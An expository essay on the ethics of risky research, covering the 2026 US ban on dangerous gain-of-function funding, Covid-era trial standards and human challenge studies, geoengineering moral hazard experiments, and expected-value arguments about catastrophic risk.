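The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could seriously damage society and that either aims to change a biological agent in certain ways, such as making it more harmful or easier to spread, or has a substantial risk of doing so. Scientists may still get federal funding for work that might have such results, but only after an independent body has confirmed that it falls outside the ban. The policy doesn't prohibit developing essential vaccines and treatments or restrict most purely computational work, and it doesn't yet stop privately funded research.

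The new system is not fully in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects NIH has flagged on hold until the review body exists and agencies have published their guidance. The deadlines are 18 October and 17 November 2026. An executive order had already suspended such work in May 2025. The order came just as institutions were preparing to follow a 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

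Microbiologists object that a ban has risks of its own. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the professional society ASM, which says the policy defines the prohibited categories so broadly that it will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer buildings and training. ASM has a strong case if Gryphon's lowest estimate is right and the research often leads to vaccines, but if the risk is near the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, better buildings would have to remove almost all of it for ASM's alternative to be enough.

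Letting each laboratory decide for itself whether to run an experiment also adds risk. Suppose an experiment is not worth its risk, and each of 14 laboratories has a 1-in-10 chance of wrongly judging that it is. If they judge independently, there is a 77 per cent chance that at least one will go ahead. Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It is a reason to have one body review such experiments, though not necessarily to ban them. However, a review body in one country can't stop a laboratory in another.

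### Research during an emergency

The American policy requires scientists to get a review even during a declared health emergency. Officials can ask for the review within 30 days instead of the usual 90 if the research is necessary for responding to the emergency and its potential benefits exceed its risks.

In *Against Pandemic Research Exceptionalism* (April 2020), the bioethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman make a similar argument about medical trials. They reject the idea that in a crisis weak evidence now is better than good evidence later. Weak studies can mislead doctors, and they compete with better ones for patients and staff. At the time, researchers had registered 18 North American trials of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, aiming to enrol more than 75,000 people in total. Many of these trials addressed nearly the same question, while other drugs went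 untested.

The RECOVERY trial showed that rigorous research could also be fast. British researchers started this very large trial in March 2020, assigning hospital patients to treatments at random. By June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from about 41 to 29 per cent. They also found that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. A doctor who had relied on the early, weaker studies might have given hydroxychloroquine and withheld dexamethasone.

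While London and Kimmelman were defending standards of evidence, supporters of human challenge trials wanted to change what risks volunteers could accept. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose a much smaller number to it. Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith argued in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020) that this could make an effective vaccine available months sooner. They proposed to recruit healthy young adults, isolate them and give them excellent medical care.

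A 25-year-old's risk of dying from Covid-19 was about 1 in 10,000. A trial that infected 100 such people would cause 0.01 expected deaths, while a vaccine that arrived even one day sooner could save hundreds of lives. Critics objected that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection or had a reliable cure for volunteers who became seriously ill. They also doubted that results from young adults would apply to older people, who most needed the vaccine. Volunteers' consent does not answer this last objection, which concerns how much good the trial would do.

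Lipsitch opposed the bird flu experiments but supported challenge trials. These positions are consistent because a challenge trial puts most of its risk on adults who have agreed to it and isolates them to protect everyone else, while the bird flu experiments put people at risk who hadn't agreed to it. Both kinds of research aim to reduce the harm from pandemics, so the importance of that aim can't explain why challenge trials are easier to justify.

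Challenge trials did not speed up the first Covid-19 vaccines. British researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021, three months after the country started vaccinating. In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*, Ben Killingley and colleagues (2022) report giving a small dose of the virus to 36 people aged 18 to 29. Of the 34 whose results they analysed, 18 became infected. The amount of virus peaked after about five days, and people without symptoms could have as much of it as people who felt ill. Rapid home tests were good at detecting infectious people. Nobody became seriously ill, but 15 of the 18 temporarily lost some or all of their sense of smell.

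A 2024 follow-up by William Trender and colleagues found that the infected volunteers did slightly worse than the uninfected ones on tests of memory and thinking for up to a year, though none of them had noticed a problem. The groups were too small to show how common this is, but the finding supports the critics' warning that volunteers were accepting a risk nobody could fully describe. People can knowingly accept an uncertain risk, so this doesn't make the volunteers' consent worthless, but researchers have to tell them how much is unknown.

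### When a promised remedy weakens prevention

Research can also do harm before anyone uses its results. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, without removing any carbon dioxide. Critics worry that if people expect such a remedy, they will do less to cut emissions. The research would then weaken efforts to prevent climate change even if the remedy never worked.

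Experiments give this worry only limited support. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had learned about geoengineering spent more than those who had not, apparently because they found the idea threatening. In an American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019), people who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and gave less support to cutting emissions. The effect was weaker when they read that it was a small part of the solution.

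Talbot Andrews and colleagues (2022) used a game to test whether geoengineering weakens efforts to prevent climate disaster. "Citizens" paid toward prevention, and a "policymaker" decided whether to use geoengineering. The citizens kept paying when the policymaker used it. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they often refused to use it even when everyone would have gained. The fear that geoengineering will weaken prevention can therefore do harm too.

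None of these experiments tested governments or oil companies, which have more influence over emissions and more to gain from delay. The evidence is a reason to describe an unproven remedy modestly and to keep paying for prevention, but it isn't strong enough to justify stopping the research.

### Why a claim to money is not a licence

A funder can put all these harms into the calculation of expected value:

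net benefit = harm the research prevents − (harm from accidents + harm from misuse + harm from weaker prevention)

Suppose a project lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill a billion people by 1 in 10,000, but adds a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing an equally bad one. It would prevent 100,000 expected deaths but cause 200,000. If we also count the descendants the victims would have had, both numbers grow in the same proportion and the project still does more harm than good. Higher stakes therefore don't strengthen the case for research that could cause a catastrophe as bad as the one it might prevent. Sagan and Ostro made this point about asteroids, arguing that people who think an unlikely impact is worth preventing should also want to prevent an unlikely act of misuse.

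The stakes matter when research risks a smaller disaster to prevent a larger one. An experiment might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million people but lower the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. It would cause 10,000 deaths in expectation. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, so it is not worth doing. If we count 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, it would save 100 million, so a longtermist who relied on expected value alone would go ahead.

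Reasons to fund an experiment may not be enough to justify permitting it. A foundation that pays for a telescope instead of bednets is choosing whom to help with money it is entitled to spend, whereas a laboratory that risks a pandemic exposes people to a danger they have not accepted. Those people can demand a justification that a rejected grant applicant cannot. As Douglas argues, scientists have a duty not to endanger others recklessly, and believing that their work is important does not remove that duty. Researchers are also poorly placed to judge whether their own work is justified, since they tend to believe in their projects and their careers depend on them.

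If a wrong answer could cost millions of lives, researchers have more reason to check it carefully. When a decision can't wait, officials may have to act on weak evidence, but they can do so while a proper trial is running. Consent also matters, because it lets volunteers choose to take a serious risk to help protect other people. Researchers who infect someone without asking are using that person for a purpose they have not chosen.

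These rules need not be absolute. Few people would forbid a slightly dangerous experiment if it were the only way to stop a plague that was certain to kill billions. But such an exception would need good evidence that the experiment would work and that nothing safer would, and someone accountable to the people at risk would have to make the decision. The size of the catastrophe helps show that the benefit would be large enough, but it isn't evidence that the other conditions are met.
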